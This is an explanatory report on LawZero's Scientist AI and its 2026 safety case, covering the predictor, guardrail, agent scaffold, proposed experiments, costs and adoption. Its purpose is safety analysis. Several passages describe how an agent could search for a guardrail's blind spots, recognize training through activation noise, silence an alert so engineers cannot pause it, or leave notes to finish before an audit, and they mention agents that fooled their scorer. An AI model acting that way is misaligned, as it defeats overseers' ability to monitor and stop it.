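Training pushes the Predictor towards the exact posterior, so the Predictors with the lowest error answer almost exactly as the posterior would. If the posterior were well above the risk limit behind the Guardrail, nearly all of these Predictors would be dangerous too. R would be close to 1, and training the Predictor better would not help.

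The rule for blocking single answers does not guarantee that the posterior's added risk is within the limit, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume it.

If the posterior is safe, readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result. With enough training, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior's, and the risk of using the Predictor behind the Guardrail approaches the risk of using the posterior there. This argument does not need R or C. But real training always stops before the answers match exactly, and the simpler result does not establish when it is safe to stop. The theorem is meant to cover every step of training, including the one at which developers stop.

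### What the safety case excludes

Bengio and colleagues address one danger, a Predictor that develops goals of its own. They leave out several others:

- Misuse. People could deliberately use an honest Predictor to cause harm.
- Honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. One wrong answer about a drug dose could kill a patient without any pattern of errors.
- Poisoned data or a rigged prior. Somebody who chose the records in order to produce harmful answers would corrupt the posterior itself, and good training would faithfully reproduce the result.
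- Hostile queries, including text that somebody has written to trick the system.
- Agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.
- Several Predictors that affect one another. Each might stay within its risk limit while together they exceed it.

The theorem does not cover misuse, which is a large omission by Bengio's own account. It would not stop a government from using an honest Predictor to find its opponents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that catastrophe is now probably more likely to come from people using AI to concentrate power than from losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

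Hostile queries matter most for a Guardrail that monitors agents. The argument for rarity is that a Predictor's errors are unlikely to be the ones that a particular harmful plan needs. But a deceptive agent could look for errors the Predictor already makes and choose a plan that exploits them. In the pharmacy example, this would be like someone reading a candidate's marked exam and then requesting only the drugs the candidate got wrong.

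Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps, and the Guardrail has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each version of a step. The chance that it passes the first version of every step is 10^−20,000. But an agent that can try 2,000 versions of each step has a better than 99.99% chance of getting a version of every step passed. The agent might also study the Guardrail's past decisions to learn what it misses.

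Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case is "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He hopes to avoid the problem by training the agent and the guardrail together. The theorem provides little protection against existing agents from other companies searching for weak spots in the guardrail. Lu and Bengio therefore treat Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

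### Criticism and replies

Most published criticism of LawZero's ideas concerns its earlier work, but some of it also applies to the 2026 proof. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, examines the 2024 mathematical guarantee for blocking an agent's actions, which holds only if the true theory of the world is among the theories the system considers. The post objects that checking this condition means checking that the system understands the world well enough, and the guarantee was supposed to provide much of that assurance. If the condition fails, the guarantee does not give even partial protection. The post presents this as a statement of what the programme still needs, not a refutation.

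The 2026 paper makes a similar assumption when it argues for accuracy. Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption by allowing theories to be written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, which should cover every known scientific model. This is a good defence for the ideal posterior, but a real network can represent only some of those theories well.

The safety theorem avoids this assumption by comparing Predictors with the posterior instead of the truth, but C raises a similar problem. Showing that C is small means showing that training does not favour dangerous Predictors, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. The reasoning is not completely circular, because outsiders could inspect the training code for signals that reward the effects of answers without first knowing which Predictors are dangerous. If they found none, they would have one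 less reason to expect a large C, but they still would not know how large C is.

One objection that Bengio and colleagues anticipate is that training might create an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that pursues a goal its designers never chose. They reply that an inner optimizer could cause the named harm only through coordinated wrong answers, so a network that contains one is just another dangerous Predictor. This is correct by definition, but it does not show that inner optimizers are rare.

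Another objection is that the posterior might favor a hidden malicious agent as the best explanation of the data. The paper argues that the posterior would then predict harm from that agent, which should make the Guardrail more cautious. Giving this explanation a high probability does not give the posterior the agent's goals.

Bengio and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that the meaning of factual statements might drift during training. Isolated misunderstandings would not be enough to cause the harms they consider, because the resulting errors would also have to be coordinated. But a single misunderstanding can affect many answers, for example if "safe" came to mean "safe according to experts". They accept that a systematic change of meaning could be dangerous, and again rely on such changes being rare and on training not favouring them.

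Some of LawZero's public claims about the result are stronger than the proof supports. Its announcement accurately calls the paper "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee", but also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem does not show this, because it gives the same limit for accurate and inaccurate Predictors. The simpler result supports the claim only if the posterior is safe. *The Case for Scientist AI* goes further and says that LawZero's training "does not produce a schemer". Even with very small values of R and C, the theorem would show only that training is unlikely to produce one.

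## What has been built and tested so far?

As of December 2026, LawZero's main papers and announcements report no results from a working Scientist AI. In late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers. Two describe the design, and the third studies how existing language models react to internal disturbances. The July 2026 safety case adds proofs but no measurements. None of these four documents gives the size of a trained Predictor or reports how well one performed.

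LawZero may have prototypes that it has not described in public. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for "training and evaluating core components" of Scientist AI at scale. This suggests that LawZero was training parts of the system or about to start, but the announcement does not include the amount of computing or the size of any model. Be Giant reported that LawZero plans to give the first demonstration in 2027.

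LawZero has also not published any benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks on which researchers compare systems. The Gates Foundation's grant, which LawZero (2025) announced in August 2025, was meant to support work on them, but LawZero's research page still listed none fifteen months later. LawZero may have needed more people. LawZero (2026) reported in June that it had about 25 researchers, wanted about 70 by the end of the year, and was recruiting evaluation specialists. It was about to exhibit at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and its announcement mentioned no papers there.

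The closest thing to a test of the Guardrail so far is a simulated game that Bengio and colleagues published in 2024, before LawZero existed. They used it to compare ways of blocking risky choices, but it could not show whether a neural network can estimate the harm a real agent would cause.

### Networks that sample explanations

The Explainer has more of a track record because it continues work Bengio did on generative flow networks before founding LawZero. These networks learn to produce each possible explanation in proportion to its probability.

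Suppose a greenhouse thermometer shows an unusually high temperature, and the possible explanations are a stuck heater, a faulty sensor and a hot day. Each explanation's score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the reading if that explanation is true. If the scores are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, the network should propose the heater 60% of the time, the sensor 30% and the hot day 10%. A network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to propose the heater every time, because it has the highest score.

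The network builds each explanation in steps, and training treats each finished explanation's score as the amount of water that must reach it. In the greenhouse example, ten units start out. At the first step, nine flow towards "the equipment is at fault" and one towards "the weather is hot". At the second step, those nine split into six for the heater and three for the sensor. The network learns these proportions by making the flow into every partial explanation match the flow out of it. It then proposes the heater with probability 9/10 × 6/9, or 60%.

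This helps when there are too many explanations to list. Scoring one explanation is easy, but turning that score into a probability with Bayes' rule requires adding up the scores of all the explanations. A flow network learns to sample explanations without calculating that sum.

In *Bayesian structure learning with generative flow networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) used the method to infer which variables influence which. Their network builds a causal diagram one arrow at a time. The main simulations had 20 variables, which allow about 10^72 diagrams without loops. A test on real data used 11 kinds of molecule in human cells. In their safety case, Bengio and colleagues cite this work as an early implementation.

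In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models with up to six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The models learned to sample reasoning steps that connect a question to its answer. The scores came from an existing language model, so they measured how plausible the steps were as text. The experiments show that a network can learn to sample varied chains of reasoning, but they don't show that the steps are true.

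The Explainer's task is much larger than that of Deleu's network, which chose arrows between variables on a fixed list. The Explainer has to choose from all the statements people can put into words. The 2026 safety case also leaves open whether LawZero will use flow networks, because it accepts any training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes. It describes training as the removal of inconsistencies, drawing on earlier theoretical work by Oliver Richardson, the paper's second author. LawZero's papers contain no test of either method on a full Predictor.

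### Can a model tell that it is in training?

A model that could tell training from ordinary use might behave well only during training, which is a danger for anyone who tests AI systems. LawZero's one published experiment examined one cue that a model might use to tell the two apart. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and then asked the model about the disturbance.

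The researchers used two kinds of disturbance, dropout and Gaussian noise. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest. Developers have long used it in training to make networks more robust, and they switch it off afterwards. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each activation, and developers sometimes use it when they run a finished model. The first version of the study covered Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A revised version covers eight models from six families, with up to 36 billion parameters. According to the models' technical documentation, none of them was trained with either disturbance.

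In the easiest test, a model read two sentences and had to say which one had been disturbed. All eight models reached around 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. Most still reached 90% when the disturbed sentence was only three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

To check whether the disturbance simply drew the models towards one sentence, whatever the question, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it detected the disturbance but still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would have been right half the time.

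Models did worse at judging a single sentence. When the sentence was undisturbed, they wrongly reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest levels tested, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo rarely reported either, although it was good at locating them. Its later training had made it more likely to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer.

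The hardest task was to name the disturbance. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate as both disturbances grew stronger. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Disturbance applied | Correct at the weakest setting | Correct at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Average of the two | 50.1% | 56.8% |

The average is only a little better than guessing, because the model nearly always answered "dropout". It showed no such preference when the labels were the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", and it then identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. This is fairly good evidence that the two Qwen models connect the disturbances with the meanings of the words. Most of the other models could learn the difference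 to some extent from labelled examples in the prompt, and three models exceeded 75% accuracy on average.

If a developer trained a model with dropout, the model might therefore recognize training even if the prompts contained no clues. But the study does not show a model using this cue to change its behaviour. The models answered direct questions, and nothing in the experiment rewarded them for acting differently. Many developers also no longer use dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues next want to find out whether models trained with it recognize it more easily. They also cite Anthropic's report that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions", so avoiding dropout would probably not be enough to hide training from a model.

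The study tested eight ordinary language models, not Scientist AI, but its results bear on LawZero's plans. Olmo could locate disturbances better than chance after pretraining alone, so a Predictor that never went through reinforcement learning might have the same ability. LawZero has suggested adding noise during training to make dangerous Predictors less likely. If that noise reached the activations, the Predictor could use it to recognize that it was being trained. Noise in the updates to the network might be harder to recognize, and a Predictor without goals would have no reason to exploit the noise. LawZero could check whether the Predictor exploits it by comparing its answers to safety questions with and without the noise.

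### What would count against the design?

When LawZero published the safety case, it said the document proposed "concrete experiments" to test the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues describe these experiments only briefly, without sample sizes or pass marks.

One test pairs a question about a fact with a question about a report of that fact, such as "the compound has the property" and "the company says that the compound has the property". If the company would praise its product either way, only the first answer should depend on the evidence about the compound. If the Predictor's two answers rise and fall together in such cases, it has learned to repeat its sources.

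Bengio and colleagues particularly want to try this in subjects where the training data contain mostly claims, but testers often don't know the right answers in those subjects either. LawZero could leave the measurements of, say, a thousand compounds out of the training data and then compare the Predictor's answers with them.

Other tests check whether the answers are consistent. A statement, its paraphrase and its French translation should get the same probability. The probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 100%, and "the compound poisons dogs" should never be more likely than "the compound poisons some animals". Frequent failures would undermine the premise that factual wording keeps its meaning. They would also make the Guardrail easy to evade, since an agent could rephrase a dangerous proposal until it got a low estimate.

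Passing these tests would prove less, because a Predictor that answered 50% to everything would pass them all, and one that took "true" to mean "experts believe it" might pass most of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore also suggest reading the Explainer's proposals. Their premise is that facts about the world usually explain the data best, and it would be evidence against this if the Explainer mostly explained people's claims by citing other people's claims.

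*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a language model tracks what is true or only what sounds true. The researchers first show the model some claims that are as true or false as they sound, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then test it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that has learned only what sounds true will do badly on these. Performance switched back and forth during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

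LawZero could run the same test on a Predictor and on an ordinary model trained on the same sources, at many points in training. If the Predictor switched back and forth as well, contextualization would not have solved the problem it is meant to solve, and a good result at one point would be weak evidence about a version saved later.

Testing the whole training method costs more. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning (further training) an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective, then checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. A fair comparison would train a second copy of the model the ordinary way, with the same sources and computing power. The design would look worse if the copy trained with the new objective were no more honest than the other, or reasoned much less well. But a bad result would be hard to interpret, because it might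 come from behavior left over from the model's earlier training, and LawZero intends to train the real Predictor from scratch. Training two small models from scratch, one with each method, would give a clearer answer.

The claim that dangerous Predictors are rare among networks with equal error is the hardest to test. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points, sorting them by error and searching each narrow band of error for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim for that band. Researchers would have to estimate how common dangerous networks are, because a determined search might find one even if they were extremely rare.

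Finding no dangerous networks would be weak evidence that they are rare. If a random sample of 300 networks includes none, the true share could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a share below one in a million would take about three million networks, and no experiment could confirm a figure like the 10^−20,000 in the chatbot example. Bengio and colleagues accept that searches can refute their claim but cannot certify it. The search would probably also have to use a small artificial world, because their definition of danger depends on the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate for the real world.

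They also suggest testing whether training could accidentally favour dangerous networks. Researchers would take networks with equal error and try to predict which are dangerous, using information that the training software uses, such as the size of its corrections to the network. Reliable predictions would be a warning sign. Researchers could then measure, in an artificial world, whether dangerous networks became more common during training.

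None of these experiments measures how well the Guardrail would monitor agents. Measuring that would require comparing Scientist AI with an ordinary language-model monitor on a benchmark of agents' actions, with the same information and amount of computation for both. If the ordinary monitor caught as many harmful actions with as few false alarms, LawZero would have to justify its method by showing that it prevents failures the benchmark might not include, such as a monitor deliberately letting a harmful action through.

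## Can a predictor without goals be turned into a useful agent?

Even if Scientist AI judged agents' actions better than ordinary monitors do, it would be of little use to a company that wants invoices paid or software repaired, because such a company needs a system that acts. If LawZero sells only predictions, customers will buy agents instead. Customers could also connect the predictions to tools so that software acts on them, but they would then have built an agent with the dangers LawZero wanted to avoid. Wiblin says the demand for agents was "the biggest practical objection" to Scientist AI until Bengio recently extended the design to answer it.

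### The argument over "tool AI"

The debate over this question is older than LawZero. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. By his definition, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

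*Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI might come up with one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. A tool would only describe the plans, so a person could reject the first. This protection depends on the description, which might leave out a serious drawback or make it sound appealing.

Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents on both cost and intelligence. If half the delay in each trading decision comes from the person overseeing the program, improving the program can at most double the speed of trading, but removing the person allows larger gains. In chess contests that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 they increasingly lost because of their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

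Branwen also argued that acting helps a system learn, because an agent can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. For example, a medical trial that stops once the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

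*Tools want to become agents* adds that even a tool, asked for the best plan, could truthfully answer that its owner should let it act. The best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of those resources.

Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are building agents because their users want them. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Today's agents get much of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict fixed data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's method resembles pretraining and that pretraining works better than reinforcement learning. But earlier in the interview, his interviewer had pointed out that very knowledgeable models recently struggled to navigate a web page until developers gave them a lot of extra training in taking actions.

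### How the Scaffold would act

LawZero proposes to put the agency in the Scaffold and leave the Predictor as it is. Bengio had already presented AI without agency as a possible first step towards safe agents in his April 2025 talk, so the idea did not start as a reply to customers. A year later he admitted that he had focused too much on the non-agentic part when explaining the project.

Suppose a company asks the system to cut its cloud-computing bill by 20% without losing customer data. An ordinary language model suggests four plans. For each plan, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely it is to meet the request and how likely it is to lose data. The safe default, asking an engineer before changing anything, carries a 0.1% risk of data loss. With the Guardrail's log-odds rule and a threshold of 1, the results might look like this (all figures are invented):

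| Plan | Chance of meeting the request | Chance of losing data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 92% | 3% | Drop |
| Move the database to a cheaper supplier | 85% | 1% | Drop |
| Switch off idle test servers at night | 70% | 0.1% | Choose |
| Ask the current supplier for a discount | 40% | 0.1% | Keep in reserve |

The Scaffold chooses the more promising of the two remaining plans and carries out its first step. It then adds the result to the context and queries the Predictor about the next step. The Predictor only answers questions. The user sets the goal, and the rule for choosing a plan is in code that people can read.

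Like the Explainer, the model that suggests plans doesn't need to be trustworthy as long as the Predictor is. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but reliable checker can use suggestions from a powerful but unreliable source. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody can verify a forecast of a plan's effects until somebody carries out the plan, whereas a proof can be checked step by step.

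An outside agent decides for itself what to attempt, and it may have hidden goals or have learned how to get past the Guardrail. If LawZero built its own agent from the Predictor, it would control the whole agent and could remove any part that had learned to work against the Guardrail. But the Predictor would need to give good estimates of success in every kind of work the agent's customers want done, in addition to the good estimates of harm that are enough for a guardrail.

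### Does the safety proof cover the agent?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that "the same kind of math" could support both the Predictor and the agent, and that either would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal. He also said that work on the agent was recent and might take "more years than months".

The published proof does not support Bengio's claim about the agent. In the interview, he promised a theory paper on the non-agentic version, and the July 2026 safety case fits that description. Its results do not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues list as future work. They do require the Scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria. Their examples include calibration and lower predicted harm, but not the chance of meeting a user's request. They leave open what requirements a more capable agent's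 Scaffold would have to meet.

The agent in the interview may also differ from the one in the cloud-computing example. Bengio said that LawZero could train the Predictor "in a modified way", so that one network would estimate both which action to take and how likely it is to cause harm. Even if the July proof guaranteed that the original Predictor was safe, LawZero would need a new argument that the modified version is safe.

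He did not give a formula, but one possibility is to turn the choice of action into another prediction:

Q(action | request met, no harm) ∝ Q(request met, no harm | action) × Q(action)

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose two actions are equally common in the records, but the first succeeds without harm 90% of the time and the second 60%. The system would choose the first action 60% of the time and the second 40%. Training would still move the network toward the posterior without rewarding it for the effects of its answers, so this version might keep the consequence-invariance that the safety case requires.

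Its weakness is the last term, Q(action), which reflects what people and AI agents have done. If they had taken the less successful of two actions nine times as often as the other, the system would choose the less successful one about 86% of the time. It would be partly imitating them, and LawZero thinks imitation is one way hidden goals arise. Designers could instead give every available action the same starting weight, but they would have to decide what counts as a separate action.

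### Choosing the best plan can mean choosing a mistake

A Scaffold that picks the plan the Predictor scores highest tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if the Predictor's scores are right on average. Suppose every plan has a 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates are typically off by about 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 10 plans will score about 58% on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 66%.

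Errors about harm are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 100 is harmful, and the Guardrail misses each harmful plan 1% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that harmful plans look more effective than safe ones because they take shortcuts, as deleting the backups did. The Scaffold then chooses a harmful plan whenever at least one gets past the Guardrail:

| Plans considered | Harmful plans among them | Chance of harm if the Scaffold picks at random from those allowed | Chance of harm if it picks the highest score |
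|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 39.5% |

The danger comes from searching through many plans and choosing among them by score, even though no part of this system has harm as a goal. If all ten harmful plans in the second row relied on the same trick, the Guardrail might either miss all of them or catch all of them, and the chance of harm would be closer to 1%. But if the Guardrail missed that trick once, it would make the same mistake whenever the trick came up.

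LawZero's argument for accuracy does not remove this problem, since it still allows overconfident answers to a small share of questions. Even a small share matters for an agent, because the Scaffold may use the predictor to score thousands of plans and act only on the one with the highest score. The search may also find destructive plans that the definition of harm does not cover.

Bengio calls this danger over-optimisation. He told 80,000 Hours that the system would estimate how reliable its answers were and reject questions it could not answer reliably. If this check caught nine out of ten of the harmful plans that the Guardrail now misses, the risk with 1,000 plans would fall from 9.6% to about 1%. It would not catch mistakes the system made with high confidence. Bengio said he had a recipe for training these estimates, but the July paper leaves their development to future work.

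He also proposes training the part that chooses actions together with the part that estimates harm, and limiting how hard the agent optimises where the harm estimate is uncertain. This should prevent the agent from learning to exploit the Guardrail, as a separately trained agent might. But a single network may make the same error in both roles. If it mistakes the old backups for duplicates, it will overestimate how well deleting them meets the request and underestimate the harm.

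A simpler remedy is for the Scaffold to choose at random among the highest-scoring plans that the Guardrail allows, instead of always taking the best one. With 1,000 plans, it could choose among the top 100 allowed. In the example above, that would reduce the risk from 9.6% to about 0.1%, but the plan would be somewhat less effective. Customers might not accept this if a competitor's agent always took the most effective plan.

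LawZero has not published a test of any of these replies on a working agent. The closest experiment is the simulated game from 2024, in which the agent had only ten options at a time. There is better evidence that the problem is real, because the OpenAI agents of July 2026 worked hard to find out how to fool their scorer. But those agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which LawZero would avoid, so their behaviour does not show how often a Scaffold's search would go wrong.

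### Would the goal-seeking come back?

A Predictor that keeps no record of earlier queries cannot carry a plan from one answer to the next. An agent has to do this, for example to keep track of which servers it has already switched off. The Scaffold therefore has to store a history and include it in each new query, which restores the memory that LawZero left out of the Predictor.

Repeated queries can also restore the drive to avoid being stopped. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of success, and the main risk is a 10% chance that an engineer sees an alert and pauses the work. Silencing the alert first raises the chance of success to about 78%. The Scaffold will choose that version unless the Guardrail blocks it, even though the Predictor has no goal of its own to keep running. Avoiding interruption helps achieve almost any goal, including one written in readable code.

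LawZero's best reply is that this agent would have no incentive to hide what it was doing. If the Scaffold queries the Predictor about whether the plan makes it harder for engineers to stop the work, an honest Predictor should answer that it does. The designers can have the plan blocked by listing loss of human oversight as a harm. In today's agents, the network that chooses a plan also reports on it, and training may have rewarded it for reporting favourably. The lack of such an incentive seems a real advantage, but it depends on LawZero's training producing an honest Predictor and on the Scaffold sending it the right question.

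The stored history could also carry intentions from one step to the next if the language model that suggests plans also writes the agent's notes. For instance, it could leave a note with an instruction to finish before an audit. LawZero would then be guarding an untrusted agent again, this time inside its own product. It could reduce the risk by storing only the results of actions, or by recording each note as the model's statement.

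An agent also has to improve with use, and LawZero's rules may put Scientist AI at a disadvantage in this. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn to act from records of what any agent did and what happened next, without practising itself. It would currently need further training to learn from new experience. Bengio and colleagues would let it learn from its own results only if they were included as ordinary records in a later training run. A rival that learned directly from each success and failure might improve faster.

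The rules for gathering information are less restrictive. The July paper allows the system to search databases or run simulations if this makes the answer to the current question more accurate. The system may use the results only as context, and any trained part that chooses the searches must be judged by whether the prediction improves, not by the search's other effects on the world. For the cloud-computing task, the system could look up which backups are duplicates before estimating the risk of deleting them.

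Real experiments go further because they change the world. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that Scientist AI had no drive to settle uncertainty by experiment and "no channel through which a user could instill one". A month later, Bengio described an agent built on Scientist AI that would choose experiments by how much it was likely to learn from them, with the Guardrail rejecting harmful ones. This would answer part of Branwen's case for agents, but it would also give the whole system a goal that was deliberately left out of the March design.

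LawZero could test much of this before building a full agent. In a simulated company, it could let the Scaffold choose from 10, 1,000 or 100,000 plans, with and without a stored history, and count how often the chosen plan did harm or avoided being stopped. If harm rose steeply with the number of plans, an honest Predictor would not be enough to make the agent safe.

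## Could it be ready in time, and would AI companies use it?

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other developers' agents. By then the guardrail may not be capable enough to monitor the strongest agents, and the companies that run those agents may not want to use it.

### The timetable so far

At the June 2025 launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on openly available models and then seek larger backers, but Canada and Germany promised their C$300 million before the demonstration.

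Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a more detailed plan in April 2026. This is how it compares with what LawZero had published by December:

| Plan | Timing given in April 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on the theory of the Predictor | Coming months | Published by early July |
| Software that sorts training data into facts and communication acts | Short term | Not among the three papers on LawZero's research page |
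| Small guardrail, or one made by further training an open model | Possibly quick, depending on hiring and engineering | First demonstration planned for 2027 |
| Agent built on the Predictor | Probably years | Still future work |

The paper came out on time, and Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) covered it on 3 July, but work on the software has been slower.

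Bengio wants the programme to give an "anytime answer", meaning a rough system early and, if there is time, one with stronger guarantees later. The mathematics probably won't apply to the rough system. He thinks that system could still reduce the risk from existing agents while LawZero works on the later one.

To persuade companies and funders, he wanted to run the fine-tuning test that the safety case also suggests, and to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with similar open models. LawZero had already found that most open models scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks. That makes it hard to show that the new method preserves a model's abilities.

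### How large must the guardrail be?

Bengio has argued that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In April he added that the guardrail should need less computing power than the agent, because it specialises in predicting harm. The difference may be small, since foreseeing the harm from complicated software requires understanding it. He expects LawZero's own agent to need about as much computing power as the most advanced models, which is more than he said "my little nonprofit" could afford.

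He roughly estimates, without giving a breakdown, that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about US$35 million from donors by April, and the government money is worth a little over US$200 million, so it has at most about US$250 million. If a full-scale training run cost US$2 billion, LawZero could pay for an eighth of it, and only by spending nothing on salaries.

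*The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) makes the gap look even larger by comparing LawZero's launch funding with the roughly US$200 billion that technology giants spent on AI in 2024. But most of that spending was not for training any single model. Money is the best basis for comparison because LawZero has not announced how much computing power it will get from its Canadian partners.

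A common rule of thumb shows why a small demonstration is affordable and a full-scale model is not:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs US$2.50 an hour to rent, training would take 625,000 chip-hours and cost about US$1.6 million. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would cost 1,000 times as much, or about US$1.6 billion. LawZero could afford to train dozens of the small models, but not one of the large ones.

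A guardrail that is weaker than the agent could still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the company's monitor. In April, Wiblin believed that Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and he thought a less intelligent but independent judge might be more likely to raise an alarm. Suppose the company's monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and LawZero's misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 3% of harmful actions would be missed by both. Adding a second copy of the company's monitor would still leave nearly 10% undetected, because both copies would tend to miss the same actions. But an agent that can try many actions may find some of the 3% that both monitors miss, and adding LawZero's monitor would also produce more false alarms.

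### Would it cost more than an ordinary model?

Bengio says Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network, training software and raw text as current models, so it should also benefit from most of the improvements that companies make to them. Only the training objective and the format of the data would change. Engineers would decide which databases to treat as verified, instead of checking each statement.

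This compares one new model with another, but a company that already has an agent would have to pay for a second model to watch it. Wiblin suggested that this would double the computing bill. Bengio called that "roughly right" and added that using a full-scale language model as the monitor doubles it too. However, a company that uses the same model as both agent and monitor trains it only once, while Scientist AI requires another training run. Several companies could share the cost of that run, or a government could cover it.

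The design may also make each training run more expensive, because the Explainer produces statements about every record. If the system had to process five statements per record, each as long as the record itself, training would cost about six times as much. The extra expense could be worthwhile if the system learned more from each record. Bengio expects this kind of reasoning to make Scientist AI more capable than current models, especially in unfamiliar situations, but LawZero has not published a test of that.

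Further training of an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, but it loses the mathematical guarantees. LawZero's safety case therefore doesn't describe the version it can afford. For a company, switching would be cheapest when it was about to train a new model from scratch anyway. But if the method failed, the company could fall a whole generation of products behind its competitors.

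### Why might a company adopt it?

Bengio thinks that companies have enough money to try the method but are too focused on competing with one another to give it attention. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company would take a large risk by moving 20% of its staff to the project, while a company already far behind would have less to lose.

Wiblin also doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that companies did not really understand the method, since he had not yet published the mathematics. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so if companies continue to ignore the method, that will be stronger evidence for Wiblin's view.

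In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A company earns nothing from customers on a model it cannot release, so a guardrail that made release safe could be worth a lot to it. But an early, small guardrail would be least reliable with these models. Companies can also use these models internally, where no customer is asking for protection.

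Customers might adopt the guardrail before developers do. Bengio expects the first demand to come from areas where mistakes have serious consequences, and agreed when Wiblin suggested banking and the military. Be Giant describes the aim as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI, rather than to the few companies that build it. If a bank controlled the software that carries out an agent's actions, it could run proposed actions through the guardrail without the developer's help. Adoption by customers would not have stopped the July 2026 incidents, which happened in tests run by OpenAI and a government institute.

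Outside evaluators may help LawZero get its guardrail into AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. If a company agreed, evaluators like these could compare the guardrail with the company's own monitors on its most powerful agents. Their presence could also reduce demand for the guardrail, because a company can cite them as its independent check. However, they study models and publish findings rather than approve each action before an agent takes it.

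### Could governments or insurers require it?

Bengio wants governments to require developers to show that their systems are safe, to a standard that independent scientists accept. He also thinks independent third parties need to examine companies' safety methods more closely, Fortune reports. He made his case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for governments to license the most advanced AI, which the headline compares to nuclear power.

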